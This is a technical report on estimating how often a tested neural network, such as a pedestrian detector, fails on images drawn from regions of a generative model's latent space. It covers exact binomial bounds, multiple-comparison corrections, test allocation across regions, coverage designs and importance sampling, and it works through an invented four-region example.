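# Estimating failure probabilities for regions of a generative model's latent space

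## From sampled failures to a probability for each region

A generative model is a neural network trained on examples, such as photographs, to produce new examples of the same kind. It turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. Engineers use such models to test other neural networks because a generative model can produce thousands of street scenes, including kinds that a camera car rarely records. Testers can divide the latent space, the set of all possible latent vectors, into regions that represent conditions such as rainy nights or clear days. They can then estimate the tested network's failure probability under one condition by drawing many latent vectors from that region and counting how often the network fails on the resulting images.

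We estimate failures separately for each condition because a good average can hide a condition with a high failure rate. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, generated pictures of minivans from descriptions of many settings and found one setting in which a standard classifier, VGG16, mistook them for snowplows markedly more often than usual. Such settings may barely occur in an ordinary test set.

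### Generator, tested network and correct answers

The generator G turns a latent vector z into a test input G(z). The latent density f is the probability distribution from which the tester draws z. It is often a standard normal, meaning that the coordinates of z are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The tested network receives G(z) and gives an answer. Deciding whether that answer is a failure requires a source of correct answers, which software testers call an oracle.

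Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gave an early and clean version of this set-up. They connected the output of a generator of handwritten digits to the input of a digit classifier, so that the combined network took in noise and gave out a category. They used a separate generator for each digit, so the correct label was known from the generator, and anything from the generator of eights counted as an eight. They called a classifier δ-correct if, for every class, the probability of a right answer on a random latent vector was at least 1 − δ, which caps the failure probability of each class at δ.

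The labels that come with generated images are sometimes wrong, though. Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people and found that four of the images were unrecognisable or had the wrong label. When a classifier gets an unrecognisable image wrong, the error counts as a failure, even though it isn't one an engineer cares about. If the true failure rate is one in several hundred, a labelling error of 4% can produce far more false failures than real ones.

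Other oracles need less than a full label. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) starts from written requirements, for example that a driving network shall not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. It prompts the generator with the "if" part and checks the network's output against the "shall" part, so it catches only violations of the stated rule. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) needs no correct answers. It starts from a real image, nudges its latent code towards another class, and records a fault if the prediction changes; in a separate mode it records a fault if two networks disagree. The paper notes that a changed prediction is not a definitive error. A rate built on these faults would measure instability or disagreement, and the disagreement check would miss cases where both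 networks make the same mistake.

The most worrying substitute is in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021). They divide the input space into small cells and need one correct label per cell. Where a cell holds no labelled data, they choose the label by a vote among the tested network's own predictions, assuming that the network beats random guessing in every cell. This is a reasonable stopgap, and they present it as one, but a network that is wrong nearly everywhere in a cell would then get a nearly perfect score there.

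### Every estimate belongs to a distribution

Drawing z from f and computing G(z) defines a probability distribution over inputs, even though nobody can write that distribution down as a formula over pixels. Let F(z) equal 1 if the tested network fails on G(z) and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is then

P = ∫ F(z) f(z) dz,

the share of the latent density that lies on failing inputs. Every estimate in this field is first of all an estimate of this quantity, or of the same quantity restricted to a region. It concerns the images that this generator produces under this latent density.

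Fijalkow and Gupta's results show how much that matters. Their smallest classifier, with standard training, correctly classified 99.79% of the ordinary test set. It scored 98.89% on images from a generator with the same standard training data, and 92.82% on images from a generator whose training data also included rotated, sheared and shifted digits. The failure rates are therefore 0.21%, 1.11% and 7.18%, so the highest is more than thirty times the lowest for the same classifier. The ranking of the classifiers also changed. A network trained by defensive distillation, a method meant to resist manipulated inputs, scored lowest of the eight on the test set but highest on images from the generator with standard training data.

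Fijalkow and Gupta also trained two generators in the same way on separate halves of a larger digit collection, and the two generators gave about the same scores. So the dependence seems to come mostly from what the training data cover, and much less from random variation between training runs. Digits are a small problem by present standards, and there is little reason to expect the exact numbers to hold for street scenes.

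Settings applied after training also affect the failure probability. Users of StyleGAN, a family of image generators, often apply truncation, which pulls each intermediate latent vector w towards the average vector w̄ by the rule w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄). With ψ = 0.5, every vector ends up half as far from the average, and the images become more realistic and less varied. Truncation leaves the generator's weights unchanged but changes the distribution over inputs, which changes the failure probability. A reported failure rate should therefore include the value of ψ.

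### Regions, shares and rates

A partition divides the latent space into regions R₁ to Rₖ that do not overlap and together cover all of it. A region can represent a condition only if position in the latent space is related to content, and in the raw normal space the two are often only weakly related. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, plotted generated digits in the three successive latent spaces of StyleGAN2. In the normal space of z, the digit classes were mixed because the class label enters the generator as a separate input. The two later spaces separated the classes, and also separated the images that the classifier got right from those it got wrong.

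One way round this is to train a generator whose inputs already mean something. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) did so in *Generate and Verify* for a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. Their generator took the true distance and the car's yaw angle as inputs, plus a noise coordinate in one experiment, and they divided the input space into boxes. Another way is to treat a text prompt or class label as part of the latent vector, so that each prompt or label has its own region. A tester can also sort the images after generating them. The region for rainy nights is then the set of all z whose image shows a rainy night, whatever shape that set has. The definitions below hold in all three cases.

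The latent share vᵢ of a region is the probability that a draw from the latent density falls in it. The region failure rate pᵢ is the probability that the tested network fails, given that the input comes from that region. In symbols,

vᵢ = P(z ∈ Rᵢ) and pᵢ = P(failure | z ∈ Rᵢ).

Since every draw falls in exactly one region, the overall failure probability under the latent density is

P = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₖpₖ = Σ vᵢpᵢ.

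Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, use the same sum for ordinary programs instead of neural networks, with regions that follow the program's branches. If a solver can prove how the program behaves throughout a region, that region's term in the sum is exact. They sample only in the remaining regions.

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a pedestrian detector receives generated street images. Each image contains a pedestrian, and the detector fails if it doesn't report one. The latent space has four regions.

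| Region | Latent share vᵢ | Region failure rate pᵢ | Product vᵢpᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day/clear | 0.60 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 |
| Day/rain | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.00020 |
| Night/clear | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.00030 |
| Night/rain | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00100 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.00156 |

The detector misses about one pedestrian in 640. Day/clear accounts for 60% of the images but 4% of the failures, while night/rain accounts for 5% of the images and 64% of the failures. The accuracy of the estimated total therefore depends mostly on how well the tester knows the failure rate in night/rain, the smallest region. Sampling from the whole latent density takes about 1,000 images to produce one failure in night/rain, because the draw must land there (probability 0.05) and the detector must then fail (probability 0.02). Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting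 (DiffTilt)*, call this product "multiplicative rarity". Sampling directly inside night/rain removes the first factor, so producing a failure takes only about 50 images.

Some statistics that are useful for ranking regions do not estimate pᵢ. Metzen and colleagues rank their subgroups by the median score that the classifier gives to the correct class, since a few badly generated images can distort a mean. That is sensible for ranking, but the median of failures and successes, coded 1 and 0, is zero for any failure rate below one half. The median ignores a few real failures just as it ignores a few bad images, so it is unsuitable for a safety estimate, which must count those failures.

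### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Much of the work on testing with generators aims to find failures rather than estimate their probability. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) formally distinguishes three tasks. Falsification looks for any disturbance of the environment that makes the system violate its specification. It needs no probability model, so its results cannot contain a probability. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the violation with the highest probability under a model of the disturbances. Failure probability estimation computes the chance of a violation under that model.

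In Ray and Thakkar's example, testing finds a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain for which an aircraft's ground-proximity warning sounds too late. This proves that the fault exists, but a certification authority also needs to know how often aircraft meet such conditions, and a search for counterexamples doesn't measure that, whether or not it finds one.

The fraction of tests that fail during a search is not a reliable estimate of the failure rate, because it depends on how the tester chose the tests. In the running example, a tester who has learned that rain at night is difficult might run 1,000 tests there and find about 20 failures. That is 2%, thirteen times the true total of 0.156%. It is a fair estimate of the night/rain rate if the tester drew those 1,000 latent vectors from the latent density inside the region. But a real search takes an image on which the detector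 nearly failed, changes the latent vector a little in the direction that made things worse, and repeats. The fraction of failures then depends on the step size, the stopping rule and the starting images, and if the search runs long enough, it can approach 100% even for a detector that hardly ever fails.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, searched for CIFAR-10 images (small colour pictures in ten classes) close to the point where a classifier changes its answer, and had people confirm that the results were valid pictures. With the same classifier, they found 4.72 confirmed faults per 100 starting vectors without truncation and 13.5 with ψ = 0.5. Their table labels this figure "Fault Rate", which suits the yield of a search but could mislead a safety engineer into multiplying it by a number of journeys to predict failures.

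The naming problem is fairly common. For example, *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses "failure rate" to mean the fraction of generated simulations that end in a collision. A high value is desirable because the method then wastes little computation on safe drives.

Verdicts on regions also don't always give a failure rate. For each box of their partition, Serrano and colleagues report a proof that the network is correct there, a counterexample, or no result. A proof establishes that the failure rate in the box is zero for images from that generator. A counterexample shows only that the rate is above zero, so a box in which the network fails on one image in a million gets the same mark as a box in which it always fails. Coverage measures don't give failure rates either. *TEASMA* (2023) describes Input Distribution Coverage, a method that partitions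 a generative model's latent space to check how thoroughly a test set covers the partitions. A test set can cover all of them without showing how often the network fails in any.

Searching for failures is still useful. A developer who wants to repair a detector needs examples of failure, preferably varied ones, and *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) explicitly aims to discover many distinct failures. The search results can also be used for estimation. If the tester knows the probability with which the search picked each test, importance sampling can correct for the uneven selection.

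### Three distributions to keep apart

How likely a picture of a pedestrian on a rainy night is to turn up depends on which of three distributions is used. The latent density defines vᵢ, pᵢ and the total of 0.00156. The distribution that the tester samples from may favour difficult cases. The operational profile is the distribution of inputs that the detector receives in real use.

The tester can choose the sampling distribution, as long as the calculation corrects for that choice. Suppose the tester runs the same number of tests in each of the four regions, sampling from the latent density within each one. The expected fraction of failures in the pooled tests is the unweighted average of the four rates, 0.0058, which is almost four times the correct total. The separate rates are still sound, and weighting them by the regions' latent shares gives the correct total of 0.00156.

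Khandait and colleagues use separate symbols for the true distribution of scenarios, the generative model that approximates it, and the tilted version of that model from which they sample to find more failures. They note that their generative model need not represent the tested system faithfully. This works for them because they are looking for failures and confirm each one by running the real system or its simulator. Estimating a probability, however, requires the generator's distribution to be accurate, because its errors carry over directly into the estimate.

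The operational profile is the distribution that a regulator or a passenger cares about. Zhao and colleagues compute their total with the weighted sum above, but weight each cell by the probability of meeting it in operation. Road-vehicle safety has a similar formula, which *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) traces to an annex of the standard ISO 21448. The expected rate of hazardous behaviour equals the probability of that behaviour given a triggering condition, multiplied by the rate at which the condition occurs. Published tests often leave out how often the condition occurs. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving software in simulation, for adding up failures across types of test case without explaining how the number of test cases of each type relates to that type's frequency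 on real roads.

Latent shares can't be assumed to match those frequencies. As Zhao and colleagues note, developers normally balance their training data so that a network performs well on every category of input, and a generator trained on such data will tend to reproduce that balance. The 0.05 for night/rain in the example may reflect how someone chose the photographs more than how often it rains at night.

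## Counting failures inside a region and bounding the rate

A tester can estimate the failure rate for night/rain without knowing how often it rains at night. The tester draws independent latent vectors that follow the latent density inside that region, then counts the resulting images on which the detector fails. The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes come from how testers choose the samples and how many regions they look at before reporting one.

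### Drawing latent vectors inside one region

The general method is rejection sampling. The tester draws z from the whole latent density and discards it if it falls outside the region. The remaining vectors have density f(z)/vᵢ inside the region and zero outside. Getting one usable vector takes 1/vᵢ draws on average, which is 20 for night/rain. If the region depends on what the image shows, the tester also has to generate an image for each draw and check its content.

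Rejection sampling becomes impractical for very small regions. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), who developed the test generator CIT4DNN, wanted latent vectors at unusual distances from the origin, in a range that contains about one in ten thousand random draws. In their experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, random sampling took an hour and about 1.5 billion draws to collect 158,000 such vectors.

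Some shapes allow direct sampling. If the region is a box and the coordinates are independent standard normals, the tester can draw each coordinate separately from its interval [a, b]:

z = Φ⁻¹(Φ(a) + U·(Φ(b) − Φ(a))),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below a, and U is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. This wastes no draws, and the latent share is the product of the factors Φ(b) − Φ(a). For a shell around the origin, the tester draws a distance from its known distribution (the chi distribution), restricted to the shell, and then a random direction. If a text prompt defines the region, the tester keeps the prompt fixed and draws the noise as usual.

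Drawing uniformly inside a box oversamples extreme coordinates relative to the latent density. For example, the interval from 0.67 to 3.25 holds roughly the top quarter of a standard normal distribution. Uniform draws put half of the samples above 1.96, while the latent density puts only about 10% of them there. If extreme coordinates produce harder images, a plain count of failures among uniform draws overstates the region's failure rate. Importance sampling can correct for this by weighting the samples.

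The draws must also be independent. Suppose a tester generates 100 scenes, makes 20 slight variants of each, and counts 2,000 tests. If the variants of a scene always pass or fail together, the tester has only 100 independent tests. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, measured this clustering in models that answer questions about pictures. They tested each question under 400 combinations of image distortion and typing error. For two Qwen models, questions with at least two failures were 4.8 and 5.6 times as common as they would be if failures occurred independently at one shared rate. They therefore computed confidence intervals by resampling whole groups of questions about the same original image.

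### From a count to a bound

With n independent draws from a region and x failures, the estimate of the region failure rate is x/n. The count follows a binomial distribution, so the variance of the estimate is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n and its relative error is

√((1 − pᵢ) / (n pᵢ)).

For rare failures, the relative error of the estimated failure rate is close to one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, regardless of how many tests it takes to produce them.

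Suppose 500 draws from night/rain give 10 failures. The estimate is 0.02, and the relative error at that rate is 31%. An interval around the estimate should take account of how lopsided a binomial distribution is when failures are rare. The Clopper-Pearson method does this by working directly with binomial probabilities. Its upper bound u is the failure rate at which 10 or fewer failures in 500 draws would be just improbable enough to rule out:

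Σ (from j = 0 to x) C(n, j) uʲ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n tests fail, and α is the error probability that the tester accepts. The lower bound solves the matching equation for x or more failures. A two-sided 95% interval uses α = 0.025 for each bound, which gives 0.0096 to 0.0365. A tester who needs only an upper bound can use α = 0.05, which gives 0.0337.

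The method is called exact because the interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions, whatever that rate is. The interval is usually a little wider than necessary because the number of failures is always whole.

The more familiar formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.0077 to 0.0323 here, and the upper end is uncomfortably low. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing classifiers under combined distortions, gives a minimum sample size for the normal approximation behind this formula. For a small failure rate p, the condition is n > 9(1 − p)/p, or about nine expected failures. At a rate of 0.02 that is 441 tests, which the example barely exceeds. Day/clear, with a rate of 0.0001, would need about 90,000.

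With no failures at all, the familiar formula breaks down completely and gives an interval of zero width. The exact bound still works, and it becomes very simple. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If 2,000 draws from day/clear produce no failure, the 95% upper bound is about 0.0015. The true rate in the running example is 0.0001, fifteen times lower, but getting the bound down to that rate would take about 30,000 draws without a failure. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is slightly higher, at about 3.7/n, so a report should state which bound it uses.

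A run with no failures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a detector that fails once in 1,000 images has a 13.5% chance of passing 2,000 tests in a row. A good detector can also easily miss a strict target. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 tests if no failures are allowed, and a detector with a true rate of 0.0005 would pass them all only 22% of the time. Allowing one failure raises the required number of tests to about 4,700 and raises that detector's chance of passing to about 31%.

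All of this assumes that the tester fixed n beforehand. TestifAI instead stops early to save computation. It processes images in batches of 100 and stops when the success rates of the last few batches differ by less than 0.005. A batch's success rate can only change in steps of 0.01, so testing stops only when the last few batches have equal rates. If a network fails on one image in 1,000, the first 400 images have about a two-in-three chance of containing no failure, and testing can then stop with an estimated failure rate of exactly zero. Arif and colleagues report that early stopping gave good estimates in their experiments, where distortions often cut accuracy heavily, but it would be a poor choice for rare failures.

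### Bounds for many regions at once

A 95% upper bound on a region's failure rate is too low up to one time in twenty. A tester who computes bounds for 100 regions should expect up to five on average to be too low, without knowing which. If the regions have independent samples and each bound holds with probability exactly 0.95, the chance that all 100 hold is 0.6%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the regions. For 100 regions and an overall error of 5%, each bound uses α = 0.0005, and the zero-failure bound becomes

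−ln(0.0005)/n ≈ 7.6/n.

When the bound is corrected for 100 regions, two thousand tests without a failure give a bound of about 0.0038 instead of 0.0015. The corrected bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of regions, from 4.4/n for the four regions of the running example to 9.9/n for a thousand. Having to test every region adds more tests than the correction does. Showing that one region has a failure rate below 0.001 takes about 3,000 clean tests, while showing it for 100 regions takes 7,600 in each, or 760,000 in total.

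Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion. Wan and Wang compared two ways of ordering tests on four models and raised the confidence level of their intervals from 95% to 98.75% to allow for the four comparisons. For the model LLaVA, the better ordering found 11.1 percentage points more of the vulnerable questions within 25 tests. The 95% interval ran from 2.1 to 20.1 points, while the 98.75% interval ran from 0.1 to 22.6 and barely excluded zero.

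A tester needs the correction when making a claim about every region, such as "no condition has a failure rate above 0.4%", or when reporting a region picked because its result looked especially good or bad. A tester who named one region in advance and reports only that region doesn't need it.

Combining separate bounds also gives a needlessly loose bound on the overall failure probability. Suppose 10,000 tests, divided among the four regions by latent share, produce no failures. Multiplying each region's corrected bound by its latent share and adding the results gives 0.00175. Pooling the tests into one sample gives 3/10,000, or 0.0003, which is valid because the allocation matches the latent shares. The sum is nearly six times larger because it allows for unlucky samples in all four regions at once.

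### Regions drawn after the failures are known

Testers often look at the failures first and then draw a region around them. This is a sensible way to form a hypothesis, but they need new samples to estimate the region's failure rate.

Suppose the detector has the same failure rate, 0.00156, everywhere in the latent space. A tester draws 10,000 latent vectors and divides the space into 1,000 small cells with ten vectors each. About 16 cells will contain a failure, and nearly all of those will have an observed failure rate of 10%, about 64 times the true rate, even though they are no worse than the other cells. Similarly, if the tester chooses a region that excludes every known failure, its observed failure rate will be zero, even though its true rate is still 0.00156.

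If a tester draws a region's boundary after seeing the data, a Bonferroni correction works only if the tester can list every region that might have been chosen. That list is practically endless when the boundary can take any shape. The tester can instead fix the boundary, draw new latent vectors inside it, and use only the new results. This is fairly easy with generated images compared with photographs, because the generator can always produce more, though checking the correct answers may still take effort.

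Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, apply the same principle to sets of photographs. They group images by a prediction of whether the classifier will be right, and require the prediction to be independent of the labels used later for the estimate. Wan and Wang likewise used one set of images to learn which combinations of distortions were risky, and measured the benefit on others.

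Le Coz and colleagues ranked the dimensions of StyleGAN2's last latent space by how much each one, on average, lowered the tested classifier's score for the correct digit. They then plotted accuracy against distance from the centre of the well-classified images. Accuracy fell faster for a classifier trained on clean digits than for one trained on noisy and blurred digits, and threes and nines were harder to classify than zeros and sevens.

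Each distance band is a region, and its failure rate is one minus the classifier's accuracy there. But the classifier's behaviour helped to define the bands, so a tester who wants to bound the failure rate in one of them should fix the centre and the dimensions and then draw new samples. Le Coz and colleagues removed the most distant samples from the plot because image quality drops there and the few remaining samples made the accuracy unreliable. For a safety estimate, it would be better to collect more samples in the outermost bands and report wide intervals, because the classifier fails most there.

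### Dividing a budget among regions

If a tester can afford 10,000 tests, the best way to divide them depends on which number matters most. For the overall failure probability, the estimate is the weighted sum of the region estimates, Σ vᵢp̂ᵢ, where p̂ᵢ is the observed rate in region i. If the latent shares are known, its variance is

Σ vᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ.

Shares that describe real traffic bring uncertainty of their own.

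The simplest plan is proportional allocation, which gives each region a share of the tests equal to its latent share, or 60, 20, 15 and 5% in the running example. Neyman allocation, from Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work on surveys, minimises the variance by making nᵢ proportional to vᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). A region gets more tests if it is large or its results vary a lot. In the running example, this gives about 23, 24, 26 and 27%.

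| Region | Tests by latent share | Relative error | Tests by Neyman allocation | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day/clear | 6,000 | 129% | 2,306 | 208% |
| Day/rain | 2,000 | 71% | 2,429 | 64% |
| Night/clear | 1,500 | 58% | 2,575 | 44% |
| Night/rain | 500 | 31% | 2,690 | 13% |
| Total | 10,000 | 25% | 10,000 | 17% |

Neyman allocation cuts the variance of the total by a factor of about 2.3. Most of the gain comes from moving tests from day/clear to night/rain. Proportional allocation reduces the variance by only about 1% compared with drawing from the whole latent density without regions.

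This seems to conflict with Fogliato and colleagues, who found that dividing images into groups could cut labelling by a factor of about ten on CIFAR-10 and about five on a collection of car photographs, though it saved nothing on a third dataset. They recommend proportional allocation as reliable. But their groups came from predictions of the classifier's accuracy, so they could separate images it nearly always gets right from images it often gets wrong. In the running example, even the worst region has a success rate of 98%, so nearly all the variation is inside the regions, and proportional allocation doesn't reduce that.

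Neyman allocation requires the failure rates that the tester is trying to find. The tester can estimate them from a small pilot sample, but this is risky when failures are rare. With 50 pilot tests in night/rain, there is a 36% chance of seeing no failures. The estimated variance is then zero, and a tester who trusts it runs no further tests in the region that accounts for 64% of all failures.

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) found in *TS-Neyman* that allocation rules which treat pilot estimates as exact can increase the error by more than a factor of ten when the pilot is small. Before each test, their method randomly draws a plausible variance for every region, given the results so far, and picks the region where one more test would reduce the total variance most. Because the variance drawn for a region with no failures yet can still be high, that region can receive more tests. In a benchmark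 with right-or-wrong outcomes, the method came within about 15% of the precision possible with known variances.

Its advantage over simpler plans can be modest, however. On a collection of online comments, it reduced the mean squared error by 7 to 14% compared with testing every region equally. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) used predicted variances to decide where to collect human ratings, and found that the same allocation principle can help or harm. In the running example, equal numbers of tests give a variance only 0.3% above the Neyman optimum, so they are probably the better choice there without good advance knowledge of the failure rates.

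Proportional and Neyman allocation are both designed for estimating the total, and the table shows how much precision still varies between regions. Equal precision in every region requires a different allocation, which depends heavily on whether precision means relative or absolute error. For equal relative errors, nᵢ must be proportional to (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ, which puts 86.6% of the tests in day/clear and 0.4% in night/rain. For equal absolute standard errors, nᵢ must be proportional to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which puts 0.4% in day/clear and 86.4% in night/rain.

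Aiming for the same relative error in every region also requires many tests. Reaching 30% relative error in all four regions takes about 128,000 tests, of which 111,000 go to day/clear, the safest region. Few testers would want that, and a common limit, such as a bound of 0.001 in every region, is usually more useful. If no failures appear, equal numbers of tests give equal bounds. A region with failures needs extra tests or a repaired detector to meet the limit.

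If the tester reallocates tests between regions as results come in, the number of tests in a region depends on earlier outcomes, and the exact binomial bound is no longer guaranteed to hold. A simple solution is to use the early results only for planning and then draw a fresh sample of fixed size to compute the bound.

### Why failure counts from coverage designs are not rates

Some of the best-developed partitions of latent space come from work on test coverage. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of a generator and an encoder that maps images to latent vectors. It divides each latent dimension into intervals of equal probability under the normal distribution. With four intervals, for example, the boundaries are −0.67, 0 and 0.67. Each image falls in one interval per dimension, and the combination of intervals defines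 a cell. All cells have about the same latent share, which suits the formulas above.

There are far too many cells to sample, around 10⁸¹ for some datasets, so Dola, Dwyer and Soffa count combinations of intervals in only a few dimensions at a time. One-way coverage is the share of all the dimensions' intervals that the test set reaches, and three-way coverage is the share of interval combinations it reaches across every set of three dimensions. In their worked example, with simple shapes and five useful dimensions of four intervals each, three tests covered 11 of the 20 intervals, or 55%. Two more tests could bring one-way coverage to 100%, but if all five tests passed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would still be 45%, even if they were random draws.

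CIT4DNN uses the coverage measure to generate tests. It builds a covering array, a table in which each row lists one interval per dimension and the rows together contain every required combination. It then draws one latent vector for each row. If the vector falls outside the chosen range of distances from the origin, a constraint solver replaces it with some point that lies within both the row's intervals and that range.

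CIT4DNN counts a fault when two networks give different answers. On MNIST, in the range that holds 99% of the latent probability, it produced 14,658 tests and 768 faults (5.2%). In the rare range described earlier, which holds about 0.0001 of the latent probability, it produced 16,073 tests and 3,145 faults (19.6%). The fault rate was higher among rarer inputs in four of the five datasets. In the fifth, a driving dataset, it stayed at 6%.

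These percentages describe the test sets and can't be used as failure rates. A covering array picks cells because they contain combinations that earlier rows missed, whereas picking cells at random with equal probability and drawing one vector from each would give an ordinary sample from the latent density. The constraint solver causes a second problem because it returns a point that meets the conditions without drawing at random from all such points. For example, the two networks were 99.05% and 98.53% accurate on the ordinary test set, so they could disagree on at most 2.4% of those images. They disagreed on 5.2% of the images from the covering design, more than twice that limit, though the use of generated images may account for part of the gap.

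Drawing new samples would give real failure rates. To estimate the rate for one combination, say interval 3 in the first dimension and interval 7 in the fourth, the tester draws those two coordinates from their intervals and the rest from the full normal distribution. With 20 intervals per dimension, this region has a latent share of 1/400. The tester fixes the number of draws, counts the failures and applies the exact bound.

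One sample can be used for many such regions, because each latent vector falls into one interval in every dimension. The MNIST generator has nine useful dimensions, divided into 180 intervals in total. About 16,400 random draws, only slightly more than the 14,658 tests in the covering design, put roughly 820 in each interval. If no failures occur, the Bonferroni-corrected bound on the failure rate is 1% for all 180 intervals at once. Getting the same bound for every three-way combination of intervals would take about 13 million draws.

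Random sampling can also achieve coverage. In the comparison by Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 100,000 random draws reached every three-way combination in the 99% range for MNIST. This took about seven times as many tests as CIT4DNN needed, but the random draws also yield failure rates. In the rare range, where rejection sampling rejects almost every draw, the tester can sample the distance and direction directly.

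### Predicting combinations that nobody tested

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, so some recent work tries to predict the outcomes of untested ones. TestifAI uses distortions of real images and sentences instead of regions of a latent space, but the problem is the same. Three distortions at six levels each, including "none", give 216 combinations. TestifAI tests the 91 that involve at most two distortions, trains a random forest (a predictor that combines many decision trees) on the outcomes, and uses it to predict the outcomes of the other 125.

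Such a model is necessary because distortions can interact, so their success rates can't just be multiplied. In the running example, the success rates are 99.9% in day/rain and 99.8% in night/clear. Multiplying them predicts a failure rate of about 0.3% for night/rain, but the true rate is 2%, nearly seven times higher, because darkness and rain worsen each other's effects.

Across five tasks, TestifAI predicted the average success rates of groups of combinations with errors below 7% overall. In the group that contained only severe, untested combinations of three distortions, the largest error was 0.109. These predictions are useful when distortions reduce accuracy by tens of percentage points, but they are much too coarse for estimating a failure rate of 0.02, let alone 0.0001. Arif and colleagues warn that the predictions can be wrong when three or more distortions interact in ways that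 pairs don't reveal, and they suggest a modest number of three-way tests if an engineer suspects this.

Such interactions are common in at least one setting. Wan and Wang tested Qwen2.5-VL under 400 combinations of an image distortion and a typing error. Among the questions it answered correctly in all 40 tests with a single distortion, 28.7% failed under at least one combination, although the failure rate for a random question under a random combination was only 0.5%. Covering arrays of 25 combinations found just over half of the vulnerable questions for the two Qwen models, compared with about two thirds for testing the strongest distortions first.

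*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) searches for combinations that badly damage performance but leave the input recognisable. It produces a ranked list of severe cases instead of failure rates.

Predictions from TestifAI or a similar model can still improve an estimate if the tester uses them to decide where to sample. The tester runs more tests in regions with a high predicted failure rate, runs some in every region, and calculates the failure rates only from fresh draws. If the predictions are poor, the intervals will be wider than necessary, but the estimates will remain unbiased.

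## Importance sampling in the latent space

Plain counting takes about a million tests to estimate the day/clear failure rate of 0.0001 with a relative error of 10%, and the detector passes nearly all of them. Importance sampling needs fewer tests because it draws latent vectors from a proposal distribution that produces more failures. It then multiplies each failure by a weight that corrects for how much more often the proposal distribution produces it than the original distribution does.

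### The weighted estimator

Let q be the density of the proposal distribution. The importance weight of a latent vector is w(z) = f(z)/q(z), so a vector that is 1,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the latent density has a weight of 0.001. The tester draws n vectors from q, runs the detector on the generated images, and averages the weighted failures:

P̂ = (1/n) Σ F(zⱼ) w(zⱼ).

The estimate is unbiased because q cancels:

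∫ F(z) · [f(z)/q(z)] · q(z) dz = ∫ F(z) f(z) dz = P.

For this to hold, q must be above zero wherever a failure can occur. Beyond that, the choice of q affects only the variance. The relative variance per sample is

(1/P²) ∫ F(z)² f(z)²/q(z) dz − 1,

and the relative error is the square root of this number divided by n.

Suppose the latent vector is a single standard normal number z and the detector fails when z exceeds 4, which has probability P = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. The tester samples from a normal proposal with mean 4 and variance 1. The detector fails on about half of the draws, and each draw has weight exp(8 − 4z), which is 0.00034 at z = 4 and 0.000006 at z = 5. The second moment of the weighted failure indicator is e¹⁶ times the probability that a standard normal exceeds 8, or 5.53 × 10⁻⁹. Dividing this by P² and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of about 4.5 per sample. A relative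 standard error of 10% takes about 450 samples, compared with about 3 million by plain counting.

The number of samples needed depends on where the tester puts the centre. The same precision takes about 5,300 samples with the centre at 2, 3,200 at 6, and 1.1 million at 8. A high fraction of failures does not mean a proposal is good. With the centre at 8, nearly every draw fails, but most of these failures hardly ever happen under the latent distribution. About 89% of the failure probability lies between 4 and 4.5, where only one draw in 5,000 lands. A run of 450 samples would miss that band about nine times in ten and give an estimate that is far too low.

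The ideal proposal is q*(z) = F(z) f(z)/P, the latent density restricted to the failures. Under it, every draw fails and has weight P, so a single sample gives P exactly. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, calls this proposal perfect but unattainable, since computing it requires the value of P. A good proposal still approximates it, producing failures roughly in proportion to their probability under the latent density.

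### Why the weights are easy to compute on latent vectors

If the tester treated images as the samples, the weight would be the ratio of an image's densities under two distributions. For most generators, nobody can compute either density, because the distribution over images has no usable formula.

In the latent space, the generator appears only inside F(z), which the tester finds out by running the test. Both f and q are densities that the tester chose and can write down. If the latent density is standard normal and the proposal is the same distribution moved by a vector θ, the weight is

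w(z) = exp(−θ·z + ‖θ‖²/2).

This takes far less computation than generating an image, and it works for any generator with a known latent density. If the latent vector includes a text prompt, the weight is also multiplied by the prompt's original probability divided by its probability under the proposal.

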